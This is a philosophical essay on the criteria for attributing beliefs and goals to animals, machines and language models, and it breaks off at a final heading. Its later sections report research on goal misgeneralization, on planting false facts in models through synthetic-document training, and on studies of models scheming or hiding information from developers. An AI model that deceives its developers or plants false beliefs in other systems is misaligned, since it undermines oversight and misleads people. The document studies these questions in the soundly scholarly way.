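Philosophers have often used a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* as an example of mindless behaviour that looks intelligent. The wasp paralyses a cricket for her young to eat and drags it to the entrance of her burrow. She leaves it there, goes in as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is in the burrow, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in again. In the version of the story that Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter popularised, she does this every time the experimenter moves the cricket and never takes it straight in.

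Fred Keijzer traced the story's history in 2013 and found that the evidence had always been mixed. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he moved one wasp's cricket about 40 times and she checked the burrow each time. But when he tried the experiment on wasps from another colony, they took the cricket directly inside after two or three rounds. Later observers, the last of them Jane Brockmann in 1985, also got varying results. Not all digger wasps, therefore, repeat the check endlessly, although writers on the mind continued to describe the behaviour as general.

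Even a wasp that did check 40 times would not have failed Heyes and Dickinson's tests, because checking could still be useful after the cricket was moved. The burrow might have collapsed or another insect might have got in since she last looked, and she has no obvious way of knowing that a person is causing the delay. To test her as they tested the pigeon, we would have to arrange for her to lose the cricket if she checked and see whether she stopped checking. The wasps that gave up checking would not have passed either. They might have noticed that checking was achieving nothing, or the entrance might have become a weaker trigger after several visits in quick succession.

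Digger wasps also learn. Timberlake (2001) describes Niko Tinbergen's experiments, in which a wasp leaving a freshly dug nest recorded where the entrance was in relation to nearby landmarks. Tinbergen moved the landmarks and showed that she used this record to find her way back. A wasp that then searches in the wrong place resembles the desert ant on stilts. Her record helps to explain where she goes, but the experiment doesn't show whether she flies there because she believes it will get her home.

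The crayfish gives another reason not to judge an invertebrate's whole repertoire by one rigid routine. Blaisdell describes two nerve circuits that drive the same muscles and let it escape by flicking its tail. A sharp tap can set off giant nerve cells within about ten milliseconds and produce a fixed movement. Gentle prodding activates a slower, more complicated circuit that gives the animal more control over its response. Greater control doesn't establish that the crayfish acts on a belief, but an experimenter who tested only the fast response would miss the slower one, which is more likely to pass a test of belief.

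### What a failed test can show

Allen and Bekoff also had two objections to the whole approach. One was that no experiment can test a single belief in isolation. If an animal doesn't do what we predicted, we can always maintain that it has the belief and change our assumptions about what else it believes or wants. The same is true of any scientific hypothesis, which researchers test together with other assumptions, such as those about their instruments.

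Heyes and Dickinson accept this and say they never relied on decisive tests. If a rat ignores a change in its reward, it may not be acting on a desire, or the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing, as the thirst example shows. They defend their criteria as practical guides. In their view, belief-desire explanation needs such guides more than physics does, because people find it so natural that they struggle to stop using it. People are tempted to apply it even to sunflowers that follow the sun and mimosas that fold their leaves when touched. Anyone who thinks that animals really have beliefs, and that belief talk is more than a convenient way of speaking, should be able to say when attributing beliefs would be wrong.

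This reply is convincing as long as we treat positive and negative results differently. Adams and Dickinson's result is hard to explain without supposing that the rats connected pressing with a particular food. A single failure is much weaker evidence, because many things could have caused it. It is more informative when researchers have ruled out other likely causes, for instance by confirming that the animal refuses the food. It is also more informative when the animal's behaviour changes in the opposite direction from the one a belief would predict, as the pigeon's does.

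Allen and Bekoff's other general objection was that the tests take too little account of an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. In the wild, food does not move away from an approaching chick at twice the chick's speed, so a chick that fails in Hershberger's runway may still cope very well elsewhere. Heyes and Dickinson reply that an animal's natural surroundings are the hardest place to find out why it does something. A reflex that evolution has adapted to those surroundings will look just as rational there as an action based on belief. An experimenter can tell the two apart only by changing what the behaviour leads to, and such changes will usually be unnatural.

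They add that the rationality they require must belong to the individual animal's psychological processes, not to evolution. This makes their standard stricter than Bennett's. He imagined animals that have many useful instincts but cannot learn, and these could meet his standard. Such animals would fail an omission test, since they could not stop doing something that had begun to deprive them of food. Whether we should explain their behaviour by beliefs depends on whether we want to predict what they will do in the surroundings that shaped them or what they would do if those surroundings changed.

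Strict tests might miss some beliefs, because a belief might affect an animal's behaviour without giving it a reason to act as it does. A person who believes that she is about to give a speech may blush, though she does not blush to achieve anything. Allen and Bekoff argued that an action could similarly fail the tests and still be a sign of a belief. Perhaps the pigeon's belief that food is coming makes it peck automatically. Heyes and Dickinson replied that we would then need a way to distinguish this case from one in which a state with no content causes the pecking, and that Allen and Bekoff had not offered one. They raised the same objection to the "cognitive map" that some researchers attribute to bees. Unless the map can produce behaviour that makes sense given what it represents, we can't know that it represents anything for the bee.

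This demand is fair, but it does not imply that only tests of learned actions like lever-pressing can meet it. The desert ant on stilts was also in an unnatural situation, and where it searched is evidence that its record represents a distance for the ant itself. To find out whether the ant also runs because it believes running will take it to the nest, we would need something like Hershberger's runway, with a nest that retreats as the ant approaches.

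## Applying the criteria to machines and language models

Researchers can test a machine more thoroughly than a rat. They can run it a thousand times from the same starting point, rearrange its surroundings between runs, and read or change any number inside it. But an experimenter knows roughly what a rat might want, because rats need food and water. A program that has learned by trial and error has no such needs, and even its designers may not know what it has learned to pursue. This difficulty doesn't arise in Dennett's example of a chess computer, because the person playing against it already knows that its goal is to win.

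### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's predictive test into a calculation by comparing two kinds of description of the same system. A *device* description lists the system's response to each situation. An *agent* description gives the system a goal and predicts that it will usually do whatever best achieves that goal. Both assign a probability to each thing the system might do, so an observer can calculate which kind made its actual behaviour more probable.

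The test system is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In a device description, its next move depends only on its last move and on what is in the cell in front of it. There are four possible moves and six things it might be facing (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons), which makes 24 situations. With four possible responses to each, there are 4<sup>24</sup>, or more than 10<sup>14</sup>, different devices. There are only four goals, one for each balloon.

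An observer who could choose among all those devices after watching the triangle would often find one that fitted. To prevent this, the researchers score each family of descriptions by the average probability that its members gave to the observed moves. They also assume that, before it moved, the triangle was equally likely to be an agent or a device. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is an agent is then

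P(agent | moves) = A / (A + D)

where A is the average for the agents and D is the average for the devices.

The odds overwhelmingly favoured the device descriptions when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and favoured the agent descriptions by about 940 to 1 when it went straight to the magenta balloon. On another run, it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. The odds in favour of an agent were still nearly 100,000 to 1, because the blue balloon was so hard to reach that even an inefficient route there was good evidence of a goal.

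A triangle that followed the walls was classified as a device. A simple rule for turning when it faces a wall describes its movement well, so it would also have no goal under Bennett's condition, even though it might seem to want to avoid walls. The comparison was slightly unfair, though, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals available to the agent descriptions. The goals allowed also mattered in another run, where the triangle headed towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The device descriptions predicted its moves far better if agents had to keep one goal throughout, but the agent descriptions did far better if agents could occasionally change their goal.

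The result also depends on which devices the observer considers. If she counts every possible computer program as a device, some of those programs will compute how to reach a goal, so the advantage of calling something an agent can never exceed a fixed amount, however long she watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, or taking into account what the observer can compute. They accept that Nozick's point about the Martians also applies here, and they call their probability subjective and their definition of agency relative.

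They also apply the idea informally to more familiar cases. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can choose strong moves without looking ahead. Describing this network as a device would require listing a vast number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

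### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett's ideas, but it measures how goal-directed a system is. In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row, with cheese to its left or right. The mouse can see the cheese and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The paper measures the mouse's goal-directedness by how much better we can predict its moves if we suppose it is trying to reach the cheese than if we guess.

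The goal alone doesn't tell us how often the mouse will get it right. The researchers therefore consider every level of success the mouse could have. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that the prediction assumes nothing except the goal and the level of success. They then find which of these models best predicts what the mouse does, and subtract the score for guessing. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, entropy being a measure of randomness. In symbols:

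MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max<sub>m</sub> E<sub>π</sub> [ Σ<sub>D</sub> ( log m(D | Pa<sub>D</sub>) − log(1/n<sub>D</sub>) ) ]

Here U is the goal, written as a function that scores how good each outcome is, and π is the way the system actually chooses. m is any model of the system as pursuing U. For each decision D, Pa<sub>D</sub> is the information available to the system and n<sub>D</sub> is the number of options. E<sub>π</sub> is the average over the system's actual behaviour, and Σ<sub>D</sub> is the sum over its decisions.

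The best model of the mouse predicts that it will go towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The average logarithm of the probability this model gives to the mouse's moves is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing between two options. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score zero. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. The researchers point out that we could give this mouse's score a minus sign.

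A system always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect. A cockerel that crows before dawn therefore gets no credit for trying to make the sun rise, however reliably the sun follows. The score also falls if a goal is easy to achieve. In one test, a program crossed a small grid to reach a corner without falling off a cliff. Enlarging the target from one square to as many as four lowered the program's score for reaching it. But the score for the goal that best fitted its behaviour stayed high, because the program always went to the nearest target squares and so looked as if it wanted only those. We had the same trouble deciding whether a frog's eye detects flies or small dark moving things.

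MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score depends heavily on which outcomes we consider. If we include the system's own actions among them, anything that behaves in a fixed way gets the highest possible score, because we can say it wanted to do what it did. This is how we gave the lectern a desire to stay where it was. For the same reason, they think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would not be very informative. The score may also be misleadingly low if we leave out the outcome a system is really pursuing.

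*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises MacDermott and colleagues' definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It finds similar difficulties in attempts to identify goals inside a system. The observer's choices affect the score, but two observers who agree on the outcomes, the options and the circumstances will get the same score, such as the mouse's 0.19 for cheese.

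### An invented example

An invented example shows what such a calculation can and can't establish. A delivery robot has learned its way around a warehouse. One night the staff move the shelves, and its old routes no longer lead to the loading bay. The next day the robot passes ten junctions. Each junction has four exits, and only one of them is on the new route to the bay.

Under the goal model, the robot is trying to reach the bay but sometimes makes mistakes. At each junction, it takes the correct exit with probability 0.85 and each of the other three with probability 0.05. Under a rival model, it takes each exit with probability 0.25. Each correct choice multiplies the odds in favour of the goal model by 0.85/0.25 = 3.4, and each wrong choice by 0.05/0.25 = 0.2.

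If the robot makes ten correct choices, the evidence favours the goal model by 3.4<sup>10</sup>, or about 206,000 to 1. If it makes four correct choices and six wrong ones, the ratio is 3.4<sup>4</sup> × 0.2<sup>6</sup> = 0.0086, which favours the rival by about 117 to 1. These ratios measure how much the evidence should shift the odds between the two models, so the final odds also depend on the starting odds. Someone who initially thought the goal model a thousand times less likely than the rival should favour the goal model by about 206 to 1 after ten correct choices.

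Four correct choices are still more than the two or three we would expect from guessing. A goal model for a much less competent robot, with 0.4 for the correct exit and 0.2 for each of the others, would make this result about 1.7 times as probable as the rival model does. MacDermott and colleagues' measure includes such models because it covers every level of success. But we chose 0.4 after seeing the result, so this slight advantage means little. The result is strong evidence against the robot being competent and trying to reach the bay, but hardly any evidence against it trying to do so incompetently.

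Ten correct choices also don't rule out rival explanations that are more plausible than random choice. The bay may have the only outside door, and the robot may simply take the brightest exit. If the brightest exit was correct at all ten junctions, a model that gives it a probability of 0.85 makes the same predictions as the goal model. The odds between these two models are 1 to 1 and would stay there after a thousand more junctions like these. To find out which is right, someone has to test the robot where the brightest exit is the wrong one, for example by putting a lamp in a dead end.

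The goal model predicts the ten choices from where the bay is, without using where the robot takes it to be, so the choices are not evidence of belief. To test for belief, the staff would have to make a change that the robot had no way of detecting, as Tom did when he moved the toy while Sally was out. If the robot then followed a route that would have worked before the change, we would have to refer to an out-of-date state inside it to explain the route. We would still have to decide whether that state was enough like a belief to count as one.

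### The coin that moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program that seemed to have one goal until they changed the layout of its game. The game was CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The program controlled the character and received only the picture on the screen as input. It learned by reinforcement, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to reward, and it was rewarded only for reaching the coin.

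During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The levels varied, so the program could not memorise a series of moves, and it learned to reach the coin reliably. Anyone watching would have said it wanted the coin. But when the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the program generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. "It wants the coin" and "it wants to get to the right-hand end" had predicted the same behaviour throughout training, as the goals of reaching the bay and reaching the brightest exit did in the warehouse.

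The researchers considered other goals that would explain this behaviour, such as reaching the tall wall that the coin had always been next to. Further experiments favoured "move right" over "move to the wall". They also found that the part of the program that chose moves and the part that estimated future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin. It may therefore be a mistake to look for a single goal that the whole program had.

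We could instead say that the program did want the coin but believed the coin was at the end of the level. However, a program that wanted the coin and could recognise it should have changed course when the coin appeared on the screen. To keep this explanation, we would have to add that the program didn't recognise the coin, or that seeing the coin could not correct its belief. "It goes to the right" predicts the same behaviour without either addition.

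If the coin was in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the program was much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a repeat of the experiment gave the same result, and that a program trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level would go to coins anywhere. Like the devaluation tests on rats, these variations separate things that had always gone together. In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained a program to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Nothing in its training had settled whether the goal was the colour or the shape, and it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time.

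### Four standards for belief in a language model

A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. Given "New Orleans is in", a good one gives a high probability to "Louisiana" and a very low one to "banana". The model turns each word or part of a word (a *token*) into a long list of numbers, then changes these numbers in a series of steps called layers before making its prediction. Engineers first train it on a huge quantity of text, then adjust it to produce answers that people rate highly.

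Some critics argue that a language model can't know anything because all it does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Natural selection rewards leaving descendants, but it produced people who keep track of the truth about some things. A language model might likewise keep track of what is true because this helps it predict text. The reply shows only that language models could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether they do.

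Behaviour is a poor guide here, they argue. We can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by offering her a dollar if one of them happens and letting her choose which. This wouldn't work with a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can see everything inside the model. They can build a *probe*, a separate program that receives some of the model's internal numbers, though not the sentence that produced them, and tries to work out whether the model treats the sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like belief:

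- *Accuracy*: where the model should know the answer, the representation is mostly right.
- *Coherence*: it fits the rules of logic and stays the same when someone rewords a sentence.
- *Uniformity*: the same representation works for different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it to produce its output.

A representation can meet each of these criteria to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy matters because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well, but a representation can easily be accurate without being a belief. Researchers can check accuracy only on questions with well-established answers, where true statements are also widely believed and easy to verify online. A probe might be detecting one of those properties instead of truth. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell built probes that did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Levinstein and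 Herrmann added sentences containing "not", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after some training on other negated sentences.

A coherence test would have revealed this problem. It also works on questions nobody can answer, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, since a coherent believer should not be confident of both answers. But many other properties, such as being true and easy to verify, are as coherent as truth, so coherence isn't enough either.

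In 2023 Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity, in cases where a model seemed to mark truth differently for positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this evidence weak, and they require uniformity mainly for practical reasons. If a model marked truth differently for every subject, we could never use a probe to discover what it believed about a new one. That makes uniformity desirable, but it is a weak reason to think that belief requires it. In McCarthy's terms, uniformity affects whether ascribing beliefs is useful more than whether it is legitimate. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense.

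The standard of use is closest to accounts that explain representation by what an inner state does for the system. Researchers can test whether a model uses a state by changing that state. Marks and Tegmark changed the numbers that seemed to mark a statement as true so that they marked it as false, then checked whether the model became worse at judging the statement. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine changing a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" in the same way. If the model then recommended taking a newspaper out in the rain, it must have been using that representation. Such tests are harder to design when we don't know what the model is trying to do, because a model that aimed to deceive people would also do better with true beliefs.

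The four standards apply at a single moment, whereas most of a person's beliefs last from day to day. When Herrmann and Levinstein wrote, a standard language model started every conversation in the same state, without anything it had picked up in earlier ones. They leave open whether belief requires more stability than this.

### Implanted facts

One way to test for belief is to try to create a belief and see how it behaves. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not*, mostly with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a language model from Meta. They tried to implant 24 false facts, one at a time. Some were plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others contradicted basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law. Another was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual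 350°F.

The researchers compared three methods: putting a persuasive statement of the false fact in the model's instructions, editing the model's internal numbers to change particular associations, and training it further on 40,000 invented documents that treated the fact as true. These documents included news articles and textbook pages, each about 500 tokens long, and the researchers mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages.

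They first tested whether a model applied the fact when nobody had mentioned it. For example, they asked it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which should be higher if the ovens run hotter. Models given the instructions and models trained on the documents both used most of the false facts in such tasks, while editing the numbers usually failed. A second language model judged which version of the fact each answer fitted, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

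The two successful methods, giving instructions and training on documents, produced different results when the researchers challenged the models. In one test, they told a model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the false fact over four turns of conversation. The models with instructions often abandoned the fact, while those trained on the documents mostly stuck to it, except for some of the most absurd facts. The researchers also told a model to *pretend* that a false fact was true. It gave the false answer to ordinary questions, but did badly when told to examine its reasoning. Training on the documents therefore had a different effect from telling the model to pretend.

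Giving a model more time to reason made little difference. The researchers implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers, and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed its position in at most 10 per cent of cases. Once, it wrote that baking at 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F. This could mean the model held the fact firmly, but the researchers also suggest that nobody had trained such models to question their assumptions.

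The model applied the false law of gravity much less consistently. After training on the documents, it used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a passage that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. Unlike the hiker's belief about her camp, what the model had learned about gravity affected one task and not another, so it falls well short of belief by the standard of coherence.

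Slocum and colleagues also used a probe that had learned to distinguish ordinary true and false statements. It classified most of the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false, both in models given instructions and in models trained on the documents. Yet the models given instructions often abandoned the false fact when someone challenged it, so a probe of this kind can't distinguish believing something from going along with it.

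A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts that the model already knew. For each of these 60 topics, they trained a probe on the other 59 to separate true from false, then tested it on the one left out. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before it. The model may believe even the falsehoods that a probe detects. The researchers suspect that the probe was responding to words expressing surprise, which were more common in the invented documents than in ordinary web pages.

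It made no clear difference to the training whether the documents came from well-known institutions, fictional ones or none at all, although a person who read 40,000 documents about cake temperatures would care who had written them. It mattered much more that the documents agreed with each other and stated the fact directly. The less probable a fact was to a model before training, the harder it was to implant. What a model comes to hold therefore depends on what else it has learned, as we would expect of a belief, but hardly at all on how reliable the source of the information is.

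By these tests, the case for calling an implanted fact a belief is fairly good for plausible news and poor for a false law of gravity. These findings are from 2025 and concern particular models. Slocum and colleagues found that, in the model families they tested, false facts were at least as firmly implanted in larger models as in smaller ones, but they note that this may not continue as models become more capable.

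### The dispute over mental language

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein defend the idea that everyday psychology might literally apply to language models. They ask whether a model has internal representations and whether it has robust dispositions to act, and argue that a system with both has beliefs and desires. The experiments on implanted facts bear mainly on the first question. The second is harder because a language model's most obvious behaviour is producing text, which by MacDermott and colleagues' reasoning is little evidence of its goals. To show that a model has a lasting desire, researchers need to find an outcome beyond the text that the model keeps bringing about by different means when they change the circumstances.

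*AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that, on a wide range of theories, *language agents* can have beliefs and desires. These systems use a language model to choose actions and store information in ordinary sentences, which their designers intend to work as beliefs and desires do in everyday psychology. The paper allows that a theory that requires inner workings like ours might still exclude them.

A sentence stored in an agent may not do what the agent's designers intended. A file that contains "I want to finish the report" might have no effect on what the agent does next. An engineer could test a stored sentence such as "the shop closes at five" by changing "five" to "nine" and seeing whether the agent reschedules its errands, tells a customer the new time and stops hurrying. If only its answer to a direct question changes, the sentence is more like a label than a belief.

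In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a more ambitious project called *thought logging*. A thought-logging system would use facts about an AI system's computations, and perhaps its environment, to list the system's beliefs, desires and similar states as they changed. It might also record the mechanism behind each one. Chalmers acknowledges that this would be very difficult, and nobody can do it for people except piecemeal. A log would also need rules about what to include. If it relied on an ordinary truth probe, it would record that a model with instructions about cakes believed they should be baked at 450°F, even though the model's output might contradict this a moment later.

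Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are more suspicious of mental language. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they criticise research into whether AI systems are *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing goals their developers did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, which they think attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory.

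In a famous anecdote from ape research, a chimpanzee called Washoe, who had learned signs from American Sign Language, saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". She might have invented a name for the swan, or she might have made one sign for the water and another for the bird. A single episode can't settle this, and people who already think of the animal as a speaker will find the first explanation more natural. Similarly, someone who reads a transcript in which a language model writes that it will hide something from its developers may take this as a plan. To show that it is one, researchers would need to test whether the model behaves differently when hiding the information would no longer serve the supposed goal.

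The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Summerfield and colleagues recommend better methods, and nothing in their comparison implies that a machine could not have beliefs. The work on implanted facts already avoids some of the faults they describe, since it defines its tests, compares several methods and includes a model that is only pretending. But it concerns simple beliefs about matters such as baking. Evidence of such beliefs is very little evidence of scheming, which would also require a stable goal and, since it has to be covert, probably some representation of what the developers know.

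Both sides also have to say which thing has the beliefs. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) is about how to individuate language models, or decide what counts as a single one. The same stored numbers can support thousands of conversations at once, and the model may play a different character in each. Suppose its instructions in one conversation tell it to be a baker who insists on baking at 450°F, and it recommends that temperature throughout, while in another conversation it recommends 350°F. If the model is the believer, it contradicts itself. There is no such contradiction if each conversation has a separate believer, but each believer then lasts only as long as its conversation.

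## Why no strict definition is needed

Donald Davidson argued in "Rational Animals" (1982) that only creatures that communicate in a language have beliefs or desires. A rat can pass Heyes and Dickinson's tests without language, but on his view it still has neither. If he was right, belief has at least one strict necessary condition, and lever experiments could not show that a rat meets it.

### Davidson's argument from language

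Davidson discusses an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a neighbour's cat, which runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see this, so he runs to the oak, rears up against the trunk and barks into the branches. People watching would say that he thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm held that they would almost certainly be right.

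Davidson asks what exactly the dog believes. Suppose the oak is the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, or up the tree it climbed last time? A person could believe one without the other, but it is hard to see what would make it true that the dog believes either. It is also unclear that the dog has any belief about a *tree* unless it believes, for instance, that trees grow, need soil and water, and burn. Davidson gives no fixed list of the beliefs needed to think about trees, but he thinks there must be many. He admits that this suggests only that there can't be much thought without language.

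In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies questions whether even our own beliefs always have definite content. She adds that even if thoughts and sentences both have definite content, this doesn't show that thoughts depend on sentences. A dog might think in an inner code of the kind Jerry Fodor proposed, without being able to speak or understand any public language.

Davidson relies mainly on a different argument, which has three premises:

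1. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
2. It has the concept of belief only if it grasps that a belief can be wrong.
3. Only a creature that communicates in a language can grasp this.

Davidson supports the first two premises with the example of surprise. Suppose he believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. To be surprised, he must not only stop believing in the coin but also notice that what he believed differs from what he has found, and noticing this means having a belief about a belief. He claims that nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to surprises of this kind, though he doesn't claim that we think about our beliefs whenever we have them.

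The dog example casts doubt on the first premise. If the cat mews in the maple, the dog may run over and bark there instead. We can explain both choices by where he believed the cat was, without supposing that he ever thought "I was wrong about the oak." Davidson's coin example shows at most that surprise requires a belief about a belief. His argument also requires that every believer be capable of surprise, which he mostly just asserts. Roskies points out that having beliefs about one's own beliefs seems to require already being able to believe things.

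Murphy's course page *Donald Davidson* gives an example in Davidson's favour. The hammer orchid has a lip that resembles a female wasp, and male wasps spread its pollen by trying to mate with it. Murphy says that a man deceived by a similar plant could have a mistaken belief, but that the wasp has no belief. Murphy may well be right about the wasp, but we can explain why without Davidson's premise. If the same few cues always set off the same movements, the wasp fails Bennett's unity condition, whether or not it could ever recognise a mistake. The dog can follow a cat by sight, sound or smell, so this reason for denying belief doesn't apply to him.

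The second premise is also open to question. *awareness of belief* describes Tom, who thinks it isn't raining and is aware of both this belief and Molly's belief that it is. One of the two beliefs must be false. Philosophers disagree about whether Tom could be aware of both without understanding that one is false. If he could, he might predict that Molly will take an umbrella and that he won't, and so make some use of a concept of belief without any concept of error. Davidson would deny that this was awareness of belief.

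### Infants, monkeys and surprise

Roskies tests the argument on infants and animals. She argues that it seems convincing only because "concept of belief" changes its meaning between premises. In a demanding sense, children have the concept when they can say where Sally will look for the toy that Tom moved, usually at about four. But children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs, so in the demanding sense the first premise is false. Some researchers think that infants of 15 months pass a version of the test that needs no words. If they do, the third premise is false instead, because infants of that age can barely talk. This objection is less secure than the first, since attempts to repeat such results have had mixed success.

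A creature has the concept in a much less demanding sense if it can register that things are not as it took them to be. Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy and put it behind a screen, then did the same with a second toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer at unexpected outcomes. Roskies counts this as surprise, which would mean surprise doesn't depend on language.

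A defender of Davidson could reply that looking longer is not surprise in his sense. Roskies herself suggests that an infant need only compare an image of two toys with the scene in front of it, and trust what it sees over the image. A torpedo also responds to a mismatch, without any notion of error. The reply is fair, but it weakens the first premise, because if surprise requires more than the infants have shown, it is harder to see why every believer must be capable of it.

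The ability to attribute mental states to others falls between these two senses. Subordinate chimpanzees tend to go for food that a dominant animal can't see, which suggests that they keep track of what it sees. Roskies concedes that there is no compelling evidence that animals attribute *beliefs* to each other, and that doing so might require language. But she finds no argument in Davidson that a creature must be able to attribute beliefs to others to have beliefs of its own.

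Davidson allows that a creature's behaviour could be relevant. Donald Weiss imagined Arthur, a kind of superdog from another planet who lives alone on Earth and has no language. Arthur finds a shiny metal and heats it in his fire, but can't hammer it into shape. He paces, then sits still for 15 minutes. Suddenly he jumps up, piles far more wood on the fire, and succeeds. Davidson objects that Weiss's description already assumes Arthur thinks, but he agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs. Anyone who accepts this can investigate whether an animal is surprised without first asking whether it can talk.

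Allen suggests looking for a similar ability to treat one's own perceptions as misleading. A thermostat lacks this ability because it can't distinguish a cold room from someone pulling on its coil. Some vervet monkeys may have it. Subordinate males behaved less aggressively towards an infant when they could see its mother behind clear glass than when she was behind a metal sheet or a one-way mirror. Mothers who had watched through the mirror attacked the males afterwards. After a few such experiences, males that found a one-way mirror in their cage spent longer examining it than attending to the infant. They may have suspected that someone was watching even though they saw nobody, or they may only have learned that mirrors come before attacks. Allen offers this as an anecdote, but a careful experiment could distinguish the two explanations.

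Davidson admits that he doesn't know how to prove the third premise, and offers an analogy instead. A man fixed to one spot can tell which direction things are in but not how far away they are. If he can move, he can take a second bearing and work out the distance. Davidson thinks we get the idea of an objective world in a similar way, when two creatures respond to the same object and language connects them. Murphy illustrates this with two monkeys that scream and climb a tree when a lion appears. One day, in poor light, one of them responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle, which gives the other an example of a mistake. But these monkeys communicate without sentences, so the example supports Roskies's objection that nothing in the analogy requires speech. Roskies also objects that a creature can't learn from another that there is an outside world unless it already treats the other as part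 of that world.

In *Animals, thoughts and concepts* (2000), Glock finds Davidson's argument from the concept of belief unconvincing, but thinks Davidson's other considerations help to show how far thought depends on language. He holds that animals without language can have simple thoughts. Murphy quotes a fitting remark from Wittgenstein, that we can say a dog expects his master to beat him, but not that he expects his master to beat him tomorrow. Language makes many more beliefs possible and lets us identify them more exactly, which is a reason to describe the dog's belief cautiously, but not to deny that he has one.

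### Six cases compared

Several other criteria remain even without a language requirement. The table compares six cases by whether a system varies its behaviour to reach the same result, whether many mechanisms serve one goal, whether the system can be wrong, and whether its behaviour depends on how much it values the outcome.

| Case | Goal-directed | Unity | Possible error | Sensitive to outcome value |
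|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No, one switch does everything | Only by its makers' standards | No |
| Knee jerk | Slightly, since it resists a stretch | No, one nerve pathway | Doubtful, since the tap really does stretch the muscle | No |
| Desert ant running home | Yes | To some degree, using the sky, its steps and landmarks | Yes, for example when on stilts | Not shown |
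| Rat pressing a lever | Yes | To a fair degree | Yes, if the lever no longer brings food | Yes after moderate training, sometimes not after long training |
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from some habits |

The river fails every test and the adult human passes them all, so defining belief by any one column of the table would exclude the river and include the human. The definitions would differ on the cases in between. Goal-directedness would give the thermostat beliefs, and possible error would give them to the ant. Sensitivity to outcome value would include the rat but leave the ant in doubt, and the same rat might stop qualifying after a few more weeks of lever training. People who chose different columns could still agree about every entry in the table.

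Requiring a system to pass all four tests would not avoid this choice, because it would exclude a patient who is awake but completely paralysed. She can believe that a nurse has come in, although she can't vary her behaviour at all. Requiring only one test would include the thermostat. Counting passes would not help either, because the importance of each test depends on the question. Possible error matters most in studying how ants navigate, and outcome value in studying why rats work for food.

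A person's belief about where food is can change because of what they see, hear or remember, and it can affect many actions, depending on what they want. These connections make the belief both useful in new situations and easier to correct, which is why the criteria tend to agree about people. If we find some of these features in an animal, we therefore have some reason to expect the others, though the ant shows that this expectation can be wrong.

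### Belief as a matter of degree

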